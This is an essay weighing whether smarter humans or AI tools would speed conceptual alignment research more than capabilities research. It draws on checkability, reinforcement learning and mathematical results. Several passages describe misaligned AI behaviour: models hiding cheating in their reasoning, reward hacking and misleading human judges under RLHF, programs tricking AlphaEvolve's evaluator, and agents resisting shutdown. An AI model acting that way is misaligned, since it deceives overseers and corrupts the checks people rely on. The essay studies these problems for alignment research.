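# Smarter Humans or AI Tools: Which Would Speed Up Conceptual AI Alignment Research More Than Capabilities Research?

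## The argument that smarter people would help alignment more than AI tools do

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Alignment research tries to make them reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The two overlap, because a system that does what its user meant is also a better product, but plenty of capabilities research does nothing for alignment. *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the examples of faster and cheaper chips and the transformer, the network design used in today's language models.

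Many AI safety researchers expect that AI will at some point be capable enough to do lasting damage if it pursues the wrong aims, and they want a working method of alignment before then. So they are wary of anything that speeds up research in general, and ask whether it would speed up alignment research more than capabilities research.

AI is one such accelerator, since language models and agents built on them already write code, run experiments and draft arguments. Another, still mostly hypothetical, is human intelligence amplification ("enhancement" for short), which would make researchers smarter. Several writers on AI safety have put forward parts of an argument comparing the two. According to this argument, AI tools mostly help with research whose results people can check, which favours capabilities research, while smarter people would be better at every kind of hard thinking, including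 the kind alignment needs.

### The part of alignment that experiments do not settle

Much alignment research is experimental. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning. They found that this hid the model's cheating without removing it. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the experiment.

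Conceptual alignment research is the part of alignment research that people have to judge mainly by argument, because neither experiment nor formal proof settles it. One example is the question of what it would mean for an AI agent to be corrigible, or to accept correction such as being shut down or having its aims changed. An agent with almost any aim has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve the aim once it is switched off. Rewarding the agent for being off instead gives it a reason to get itself shut down. It is also unclear what should count as accepting correction, since an agent might obey every order to stop but be so persuasive that nobody ever gives one. An experimenter can count how often a model obeys stop commands, but cannot learn from the count whether obedience to those commands was the right thing to ask for.

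Another conceptual question is whether good behaviour in a weak system is evidence about how a stronger one will behave. A weak system might behave well because training gave it the aims its developers wanted, or because it could not get away with behaving badly. Both explanations predict the same test results unless the system is strong enough to get away with bad behaviour, and developers cannot safely test a system that strong. Experiments help a little, since researchers can compare models of several sizes and look for a trend, but they still have to argue about whether the trend continues beyond the largest model tested.

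People often call this kind of work preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field whose workers do not yet agree on the questions, the methods or what counts as progress. Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. Researchers in a settled science do not disagree in this way. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), an essay on how human intelligence amplification might raise the risk of extinction from AI, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes the problems of alignment as ones where researchers do not know what questions to ask and lack the ideas they would need to ask them.

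### What human intelligence amplification is

Human intelligence amplification means any method of making people, living or not yet born, more intelligent than they would otherwise be. Benson-Tilsen, who works on the subject, is mainly interested in gains of 30 or 50 IQ points. IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a 50-point gain would turn an average person into a genius. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets a higher target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance.

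The *Overview* presents germline engineering as the most promising approach: making a child from a cell whose genome carries many of the genetic variants associated with higher IQ. Genetic scores already account for more than 12% of the variation in IQ, and Benson-Tilsen calculates that very strong selection on them could add about 50 points. Nobody yet knows how to give such a cell the pattern of chemical marks on its DNA that a healthy embryo needs, and the child would then have to grow up. Editing genes in adult brains would avoid that wait, but many of the relevant genes are no longer active by adulthood, and Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations. Other proposals include brain emulation (scanning a brain and running it as software), transplants of lab-grown neurons, and electrodes that link distant parts of one brain or connect two brains.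 Current implants offer fewer than 10,000 connections, and a large effect within one brain would probably require more than a million.

The list also includes better tools and habits of thought, from the printing press to mathematical proof, so the boundary between enhancement and AI tools is a little unclear. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), concedes that enhanced human labour is sometimes hard to distinguish from ordinary human labour with new tools. The *Overview* dismisses language models as a route to strong amplification in one word, "no". Here, enhancement means a change in a person's own ability to think.

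Many people object to the germline methods for reasons unrelated to research speed. When Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) proposed that charitable donors fund them, commenters raised the history of eugenics and the danger that a genetically favoured group would treat everyone else as inferior.

### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI tools speed up research most where people can check results quickly and cheaply.
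2. Capabilities research is easier to check than conceptual alignment research.
3. Higher human intelligence raises ability at all hard thinking, including thinking about problems that give no feedback.
4. Conceptual alignment work is a bottleneck to making very capable AI safe.

The conclusion is that enhancement shifts the balance towards alignment and AI tools shift it away.

Premise 1 rests on how people build and use AI tools. Developers can train a model repeatedly on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. A researcher with a quick way to check answers can also ask a model for fifty attempts and keep the one that works; without it, somebody has to read all fifty. *Anti slop interventions*, a LessWrong discussion, extrapolates that developers will make tools that impress users over hours, then over days and weeks, while mistakes that come to light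 only after months or years will remain. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones, presents a more general economic model in which a field's gains from AI depend on the share of its research tasks that AI performs, AI's productivity at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. In these terms, Premise 1 is that checkability largely determines the share and the productivity.

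Capabilities researchers can often check their success against a benchmark score or the cost of training. In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter argued that revenue is the final test of capabilities work, whereas only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate. However, premise 2 compares capabilities only with the *conceptual* part of alignment. Alignment experiments on existing models can also be checked, and AI tools should speed them up, so how much the tools favour capabilities over alignment as a whole depends on how much of the remaining alignment work is conceptual.

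Premise 3 draws on a well-known finding in psychology that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations general intelligence, or *g*. If enhancement raised *g*, one would expect gains on all kinds of mental tasks, and supporters do expect them. A call for projects in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's HSEE grant round lists philosophical problem solving first among the capacities to be increased. But most of the tests behind *g* have answer keys, so the premise extrapolates from this evidence to problems without them.

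As for premise 4, Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, will take a good deal more conceptual research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic, though, that people can build an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts without needing major conceptual advances. If that is right, people could build this AI first and hand it much of the conceptual work, and the bottleneck would matter far less.

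Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that enhancement would speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. Premise 3 covers *all* hard thinking, and capabilities research involves plenty of it, so smarter people would speed up both fields. The argument also needs the premise that capabilities research depends more on things intelligence does not supply, such as chips, electricity and time for training runs, so that the same gain in ability speeds it up less. A weaker conclusion, that enhancement is better for alignment relative to capabilities than AI tools are, doesn't need this premise. It could be true even if enhancement helped capabilities somewhat more than alignment.

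### The differential effect

A single ratio makes these claims easier to compare. Call the factor by which a field's yearly progress rises, compared with the same field unaided, its speedup. The differential effect of a method is then

differential effect = speedup of alignment research ÷ speedup of capabilities research.

A differential effect above 1 favours alignment, and one below 1 favours capabilities. The modest conclusion is that human enhancement has a higher differential effect than AI tools. The stronger conclusion is that the effect is above 1 for enhancement and below 1 for AI tools.

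An AI tool can speed up alignment research and still leave it further behind if the tool speeds up capabilities research more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment needs 20 more years of work at its present pace and that dangerously capable AI is 16 years away. Without the tool, alignment researchers will have done 80% of their work when the dangerous AI arrives, and will finish four years late. Now suppose everyone gets a tool that doubles the pace of alignment research and quadruples the pace of capabilities research. Alignment will take 10 years, but the dangerous AI will arrive in four. Alignment researchers will have done 40% of their work by then, and will finish six years late.

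| Alignment speedup | Capabilities speedup | Differential effect | Alignment ready after | Dangerous AI after | Alignment work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 years | 16 years | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 years | 4 years | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 years | 8 years | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 6.7 years | 8 years | all, 1.3 years early |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. If alignment needs *A* years unaided and dangerous AI is *C* years away, researchers will finish a share *C*/*A* of the work in time. Speedups of *a* for alignment and *c* for capabilities shorten the wait to *C*/*c* years, and in each of those years alignment researchers do *a* years' worth of work, so the share becomes (*C*/*A*) × (*a*/*c*). The differential effect, *a*/*c*, therefore multiplies the share that researchers would have finished anyway. In the example, it has to reach 1.25 for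 alignment to be ready in time. An equal speedup leaves the share unchanged, and Benson-Tilsen makes the same point about enhancement: if it helped both fields equally, alignment would be no more likely to finish first.

The rule assumes that both speedups begin at the same time. AI tools already exist, but a child conceived today would still be at school when the 16 years ran out. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen calls this a very common objection. Reprogenetics is biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children, and AGI is artificial general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen answers in *New cause area* that nobody should be very confident of AGI within 15 years, and that even a pause in AI development would eventually need some way out.

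### Who holds the argument and who doubts it

The premises of this argument come from different writers. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* states the worry about AI tools, that safety research may be harder to verify than capabilities research and more dependent on conceptual breakthroughs. It then argues that safety research is not so drastically different from research in other fields.

The case for enhancement comes mainly from Benson-Tilsen, who argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that problems that allow only one attempt depend especially on foresight, and so on brainpower. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, also think that making humans smarter might make it possible to solve alignment. But they do not expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies, and want governments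 to halt the race first. If capabilities research stopped, enhancement would only need to help alignment, and its differential effect would not have to be above 1.

Benson-Tilsen also raises doubts. *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons why enhancement might help capabilities more than alignment, though Benson-Tilsen does not believe all of them. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement but thinks it unwise to rely on it, and doubts that people with much greater powers would be safe merely because their motives are human. AI tools that help only alignment may also be hard to build, according to *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, because a model that learns to reason well about one messy subject will probably reason better about others, including capabilities research.

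## What it means for research to be checkable

A research task is checkable if people can reliably tell right results from wrong ones, or at least better results from worse. Checking can be much easier than doing. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also gives an example of the reverse. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

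A task can also become checkable when somebody finds a test for it. Reading a program for mistakes is slow, but once somebody has written good tests, a computer can check programs in seconds. Parts of alignment research have become checkable this way. Carlsmith points out that researchers can now run experiments on some questions about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to serve other aims, whereas earlier discussions were more theoretical.

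### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people mainly check whether an exact measurement improved, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. Capabilities researchers have many of these measurements, and alignment researchers have some, including how often a model cheats on its tasks or flatters its users.

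In normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or whether an explanation fits the rest of the data. Scientists have still made steady progress and mostly come to agree, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments and formal methods such as proof. Scientists have a harder time where these methods are weaker. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited access to living brains, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Carlsmith counts biology and physics as normal science, along with parts of capabilities research and experimental alignment research.

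Conceptual research, such as work on the alignment questions described earlier, is research that people have to judge mainly by argument. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. People have to judge this work without first seeing the answer. Carlsmith thinks they do so rather badly, since disagreements in these subjects are widespread and long-lasting. Carlsmith's plan for automating alignment research therefore starts with the experimental part.

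Mathematicians, like philosophers, work mostly by thinking. Carlsmith still puts mathematics in normal science because mathematicians have strong, well-established methods for deciding whether a proof is correct, and had them long before computers could check proofs. Carlsmith concedes there is a case for moving the question "is this maths correct?" into the number-go-up group.

Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people check it, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that this understates how much normal science depends on conceptual work. They had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about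 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only produce the same two figures, so somebody has to think of the possibility that one experiment measured something else, such as how soon the chemical leaves the gap between two nerve cells.

Carlsmith agreed that scientists need this kind of thinking, but replied that others can probably test an explanation once somebody has suggested it. The commenter objected that a researcher can usually confirm a flaw that an AI points out in a theory, but can't confirm an AI's report that the theory has no flaws. This objection seems stronger to me for alignment, because the claim that an AI system is safe is largely a claim that nobody has overlooked a danger.

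Another commenter thought the three kinds were a distraction and that all that matters is how easy the research is to check. Carlsmith accepted this, but still wanted to explain what makes checking easy. The same commenter argued that checks help a whole field settle disputes. A few geologists could recognise early, from indirect evidence, that continents move, and then collect more evidence until the doubters accepted it. Philosophers have no such way to settle an argument, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can get promoted and hire others who agree. A conceptual alignment researcher could therefore be right and still fail to convince the people who decide what to build.

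### What "fast feedback" can mean

People often say that capabilities research has fast feedback. They may mean that results arrive soon, cost little, measure what matters, or are safe to obtain. A test can have some of these properties without the others.

| Test | Result arrives in | Cost | Measures what matters? | Safe to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program's test suite | seconds | very low | only as far as the tests cover it | yes |
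| Trying a drug on cells in a dish | days | low | partly | yes |
| Giving the drug to patients | months or years | high | yes | not if the drug is harmful |
| Training a very large AI model | months | very high | yes, if the question is how well the design works at that size | usually |
| Letting a superintelligence act freely | unknown | possibly everything | yes | no |

Writers on AI training have made similar lists. Wei proposes that an AI is easy to train on a task if everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows the quality of the solution, and the scores can rank solutions. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), requires only that the AI can start again, make many attempts, and receive a reward. Neither list includes safety, although Karpathy's first requirement implies some of it, since nobody can start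 again after a catastrophe.

### When the direct test is too dangerous

The table's two drug tests come from *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note Charlie Griffin wrote for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to find out what it does, but the drug may kill them. Testing it on cells is safe, but a drug that works on cells may not work in people. Griffin argues that capabilities and alignment researchers both have to trade directness against safety, and that this tradeoff may be much worse for alignment researchers.

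Griffin imagines a developer training an AI to be economically productive by rewarding it for profits in a simulated trading account, for profits in a real account, or for raising the value of a company by any legal means. Each option is a more direct test than the one before it, and also a riskier one. But the risk rises gradually. Even an irresponsible developer who let AIs run real companies could probably watch several of them fail and learn something each time.

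The direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe, but if it did, it would be too late to retrain it. Safer tests are less direct, and some are bad substitutes. For example, a developer who rewards an AI for alignment research that looks good to human evaluators might get research that looks good to them but isn't.

Griffin's claim is about how dangerous the feedback is. Griffin does not say that automating capabilities research is safe, because the productive AI might turn out to be misaligned. The argument also does not depend on how rarely feedback arrives, a problem that Griffin thinks affects the two fields more equally.

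Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely run the direct test, but does not think this rules out learning about alignment from experiments. People often predict things they have not observed. For example, someone who knows Bob well doesn't need to hand him a knife to be confident that he won't stab them. The analogy is limited, because we have seen many people like Bob holding knives but never a superintelligence with a real chance to take over. How much the lack of a direct test matters depends, as Griffin also recognises, on how much we can learn about superhuman models from experiments with present ones, and on whether models improve gradually enough for each prediction to be a short step from the last.

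Mistakes are also easier to repair in capabilities research. Carlsmith writes that developers can redo a training run spoiled by an AI's cheating or flattery, but they may not get another try if the same behavior spoils the safety case, the argument that a system won't do anything catastrophic.

### How a reliable score helps in training

Premise 1 relies on using feedback in two separate ways, to train a better model and to pick out the best work of an existing one.

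The training method is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed account of it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, its model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program compared each final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, and ran each piece of code against prepared tests. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for laying out its answers in the required format. The training process then compared each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

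advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0, leaving aside the reward for format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so the model must sometimes get the task right.

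R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, more than five million in total. People could not have marked that many by hand at any reasonable cost. Over the training, its single-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's results also show that slow feedback can limit training. Software engineering has tests too, but they took so long to run that the company did little large-scale reinforcement learning on it, and the finished model, R1, was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek's earlier model. Speed was the only problem there, but for writing DeepSeek had the harder problem of finding a reliable way to score the output.

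### How a reliable score helps in use

A score can also help without further training. Google's AlphaEvolve, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies to mathematical problems, keeps a collection of programs that each encode a possible solution. A language model changes some of the better ones, a scoring program called the evaluator grades the results, and the highest-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. The user normally supplies the evaluator, which in a packing problem might measure how densely the shapes fit together.

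*AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives more of this work to agents. Several search in parallel, and each can write and run its own experiments before submitting a program to the evaluator. Each agent also occasionally receives some of the best programs its neighbours have found.

Wei contrasts this with ordinary machine learning, where a model that does well only on the problems it practised is normally a failure, because its developers wanted it to handle new ones. But a mathematician who wants a solution to one unsolved problem doesn't care whether the method works on anything else.

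Many attempts can make up for a low success rate if a reliable test can identify the right answers. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one right answer. But even an automated test can be unreliable. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studies how people work with AlphaEvolve, the system sometimes finds programs that trick the evaluator into raising their score by returning an unexpected type of data.

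### Why human approval is a poor score

People can judge answers that no program can. Their judgment may be good enough if they can recognise mistakes. On conceptual questions they often can't, and then both uses of feedback go wrong.

Suppose a reviewer of the same 50 attempts accepts every right answer but also one in five of the wrong ones. On average the reviewer will accept 12 answers, of which only two or three are right. With 500 attempts, the reviewer will accept ten times as many answers, but the same proportion of them will be wrong. Keeping only the most convincing answer might not help either, since a wrong answer can be very convincing.

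Training can do more damage, because it changes the model. If wrong answers win approval, the model learns to give more answers like them. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. This adds another weakness, because the reward model can make the same mistakes as the people it imitates, as well as some of its own.

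DeepSeek used reward models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that using them for more steps might lead to reward hacking. Model judges can cause problems even in mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model using scores from a second model, which had been trained to judge answers. After about 450 rounds, the judge's scores had moved far from those of GPT-4o, which the researchers used as their standard of correctness. This did not happen when fixed rules were used to judge the answers.

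The best-known experiment on human approval is much weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, people approved the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more correct. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, advised by Micah Carroll, report serious faults in the experiment's code. The reward model never saw the stories. The model in training saw such short extracts that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from them, so it learned to sound convincing because it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

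Chandna and Fluri repeated one version of the story experiment with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they skipped one comparison that would have separated the effects of their changes, partly because each run needed eight specialised chips for about three days. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they report that commercial systems trained on user feedback have done so.

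I think approval can be a useful score when being right is the easiest way to win it. It is less useful when judges can't tell whether an answer is right. Adding more judges won't necessarily help, because averaging their opinions removes errors that differ from judge to judge but not errors they all share. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, calls tasks hard to supervise when they lack clear evaluation criteria and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. On other questions, reviewers may have no idea what to think of an answer, which Carlsmith calls cluelessness, and then there is no score to use.

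### Revenue as the final test

Much of capabilities research also looks hard to check, but people can measure its consequences later. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a research idea is promising or, in Griffin's example, whether a company has written a good document about its culture. But a good research idea should eventually improve a benchmark score, and a good company culture should eventually improve profits.

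The commenter on Carlsmith's essay who called revenue the final test of capabilities research also suggests that the world's output of chips and electricity could later serve as a test. Alignment research can be tested only by human judgement. If this difference makes capabilities research inherently easier to automate, the commenter adds, no amount of work on automating alignment could change that.

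Revenue is not a very good test by the standards above. It arrives late, it depends on marketing and competitors, and a company can seldom trace it to one change in how it trained a model, so developers can't use it to choose quickly between two experiments. It also partly measures approval, since customers may pay for a chatbot that flatters them. But it is useful as a check on the quicker tests. If a company improves its benchmark scores for a year and customers find the product no better, the company has learned that it was using the wrong benchmarks.

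Alignment research gets some of this correction too, because customers object to a product that ignores their instructions or deletes their files. Revenue is least useful as a check on a system that behaves well only while people can correct it, because that system would sell as well as an aligned one until it failed.

### Three hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply to a Sudoku or a benchmark score, but harder to apply to some of what alignment and capabilities researchers produce.

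Suppose a researcher defines a corrigible agent as one that stops whenever somebody orders it to, then proves that an idealised agent with perfect reasoning and certain fixed preferences is corrigible. Other mathematicians or a computer could check the proof, but they couldn't check whether the definition was the right one. The persuasive agent mentioned earlier would satisfy it, because nobody ever orders that agent to stop. Carlsmith observes that in formal work on alignment, the definition is often supposed to be a large part of the contribution. By Carlsmith's standard, the proof is normal science and the choice of definition is conceptual research, even though both appear in the same paper.

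A company can find out whether a new design works better at the largest size by training a model of that size. This measures the right thing and is usually safe, but the run can take months and costs so much that the company can't try a thousand designs and keep the best. It will probably try them on small models first, and accept the risk that the best design there won't be the best at full size. So a checkable task can still give an AI tool very little to practise on. Alignment experiments often cost less, since according to Carlsmith many of them need much less computing power than capabilities experiments do.

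Developers can get a result from an honesty benchmark within minutes, at little cost and no risk. Such a benchmark might consist of a thousand factual questions with known answers, and score a model by the share it gets right. But a model that doesn't know an answer would lose as many points as one that knows it and lies, so a developer could raise the score by teaching the model more facts. The benchmark also covers only questions on which people could catch the model lying, and developers need to know what it does on other questions too. A better benchmark might compare what a model says with other evidence of what it knows. To choose that evidence, though, researchers would have to decide what it means for a model to know something and to lie about it, and a benchmark score can't settle that.

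## What AI has achieved where results can be checked

If AI tools speed up research most where people can check the results, their biggest successes should come in subjects with a reliable test for a right answer, even when that answer is very hard to find. Mathematics is the obvious place to look, because some of the most capable people alive have failed to solve its open problems, and mathematicians are unusually good at telling a correct proof from a wrong one.

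### Mathematics in 2026

In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Within a year, Fortune (2026) reported, they had progressed to problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof.

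In July, work with Anthropic's Claude Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It was that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. To check a counterexample, one confirms that the determinant is constant and nonzero and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to undo. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

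The next two problems were more famous. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which is about whether the equations for a flowing fluid always have smooth solutions. According to Hong Ji-hee (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24, thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and using about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

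Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. By the next day independent mathematicians had run the proof through several checking programs, all of which accepted it.

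The programs check the steps, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines. A mathematician only has to read the statement at the end of the proof and confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann had already stated.

These results are strong evidence that difficulty alone does not stop AI tools when a good test is available. They are weaker evidence about how much AI has sped up mathematics as a whole, because AI companies pick famous problems and announce the ones they solve, which makes it hard to know how many attempts failed.

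It is also unclear how much of the thinking came from people. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and steered the search towards a setting where two ideas could be combined, while Claude supplied an important step near the end. The origin of OpenAI's approach to Navier–Stokes is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Alpöge, says OpenAI took up the problem after hearing about their work and copied an approach they had spent months developing. OpenAI denies having had access to it.

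### A proof that nobody can read

Alpöge also tried to write out the Riemann proof for human readers. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that the attempt passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't understand why it is true.

Many of them had already objected to this way of doing mathematics. Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest prize, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the conceptual understanding mathematicians are after. The two used to go together because whoever solved a famous problem nearly always needed new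 ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. If companies produce answers faster than anyone can digest them, the answers stop being a sign of understanding. Tao objected even though he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the objections will become less convincing over time. In his contribution to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. Interpreting what an AI produces may likewise take many mathematicians, which he doesn't think is necessarily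 a fault.

An unreadable proof might be good enough for alignment, but researchers would first need the right definition of safety. Finding one is closer to the part of mathematics where people choose definitions and decide which questions are worth asking. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing quoted by The Washington Post (2026), thinks mathematicians may do more of this work as AI takes over other parts. Sébastien Bubeck, an AI researcher quoted in the same article, thinks current models are weak at understanding why a problem is worth working on, because they have no broader programme of their own. The famous results of 2026 don't show whether AI is good at this kind of work, because people had posed each question long before.

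### Choosing experiments

Capabilities researchers mostly run experiments, and an AI that writes code well may still judge poorly which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgement separately from coding skill, using eight research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data for language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested proposes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single specialised chip.

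In one example task, which was published but not used in the test, the researcher must select 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good text in all nine languages. The researcher therefore has to decide, for example, how often to repeat the few Zulu pages and how strictly to filter the many Chinese ones.

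Each run allows 40 hours of chip time. The researcher sees a score for every submission, but the final result comes from separate data whose scores it never sees. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same limits and coding AI, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

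Jaffe and Sherburn express the comparison as a multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needs to reach it.

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas doubling took 14 months before that.

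The models' final results have improved more steadily. Relative to the experts' results, and ignoring the time taken, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of speeding up. Most of the recent acceleration has therefore come from models reaching good results sooner rather than reaching better ones.

A multiplier of 2.3 on these tasks does not mean that AI research as a whole goes 2.3 times as fast, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave each researcher one chip and a preselected problem. A company has to choose its own problems, and its progress also depends on how much computing power it can buy. Still, the result shows that AI tools can now help with more than coding on well-defined tasks. Since the tasks include modelling human preferences and resisting hostile prompts, some of the benefit would go to alignment researchers.

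### When the score is missing

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. They warn that this may overstate how well the models would do in real AI research, where people often have to invent their own measure of progress. So they also made harder versions of four tasks, in which the researcher gets no scores, no data to practise scoring on and no explanation of how the scoring works. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

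This is close to a direct test of the first premise, since the problems and models stayed the same and only the feedback changed. It supports the premise only weakly. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the scores while they worked, and nobody measured how much worse they would have done without them. If people would also lose half their efficiency, AI tools would help just as much without the scores as with them.

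The models could also partly replace what they had lost by building their own test sets, which they did in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often assembled these from public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. This approach requires a hidden score that someone can try to estimate, so a philosopher working out what counts as accepting correction can't make a test set in the same way.

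Even when their experiments were scored, the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The most successful people first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Other tests have found the same weakness. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments, then rank them before seeing any results. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new, though only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. The models' top choices matched the auditors' more often than random picks would. But Kanke could not show that the rankings did better than simply picking the first experiment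 each model wrote down. Both the positive and negative findings are tentative because the auditors were themselves AI models.

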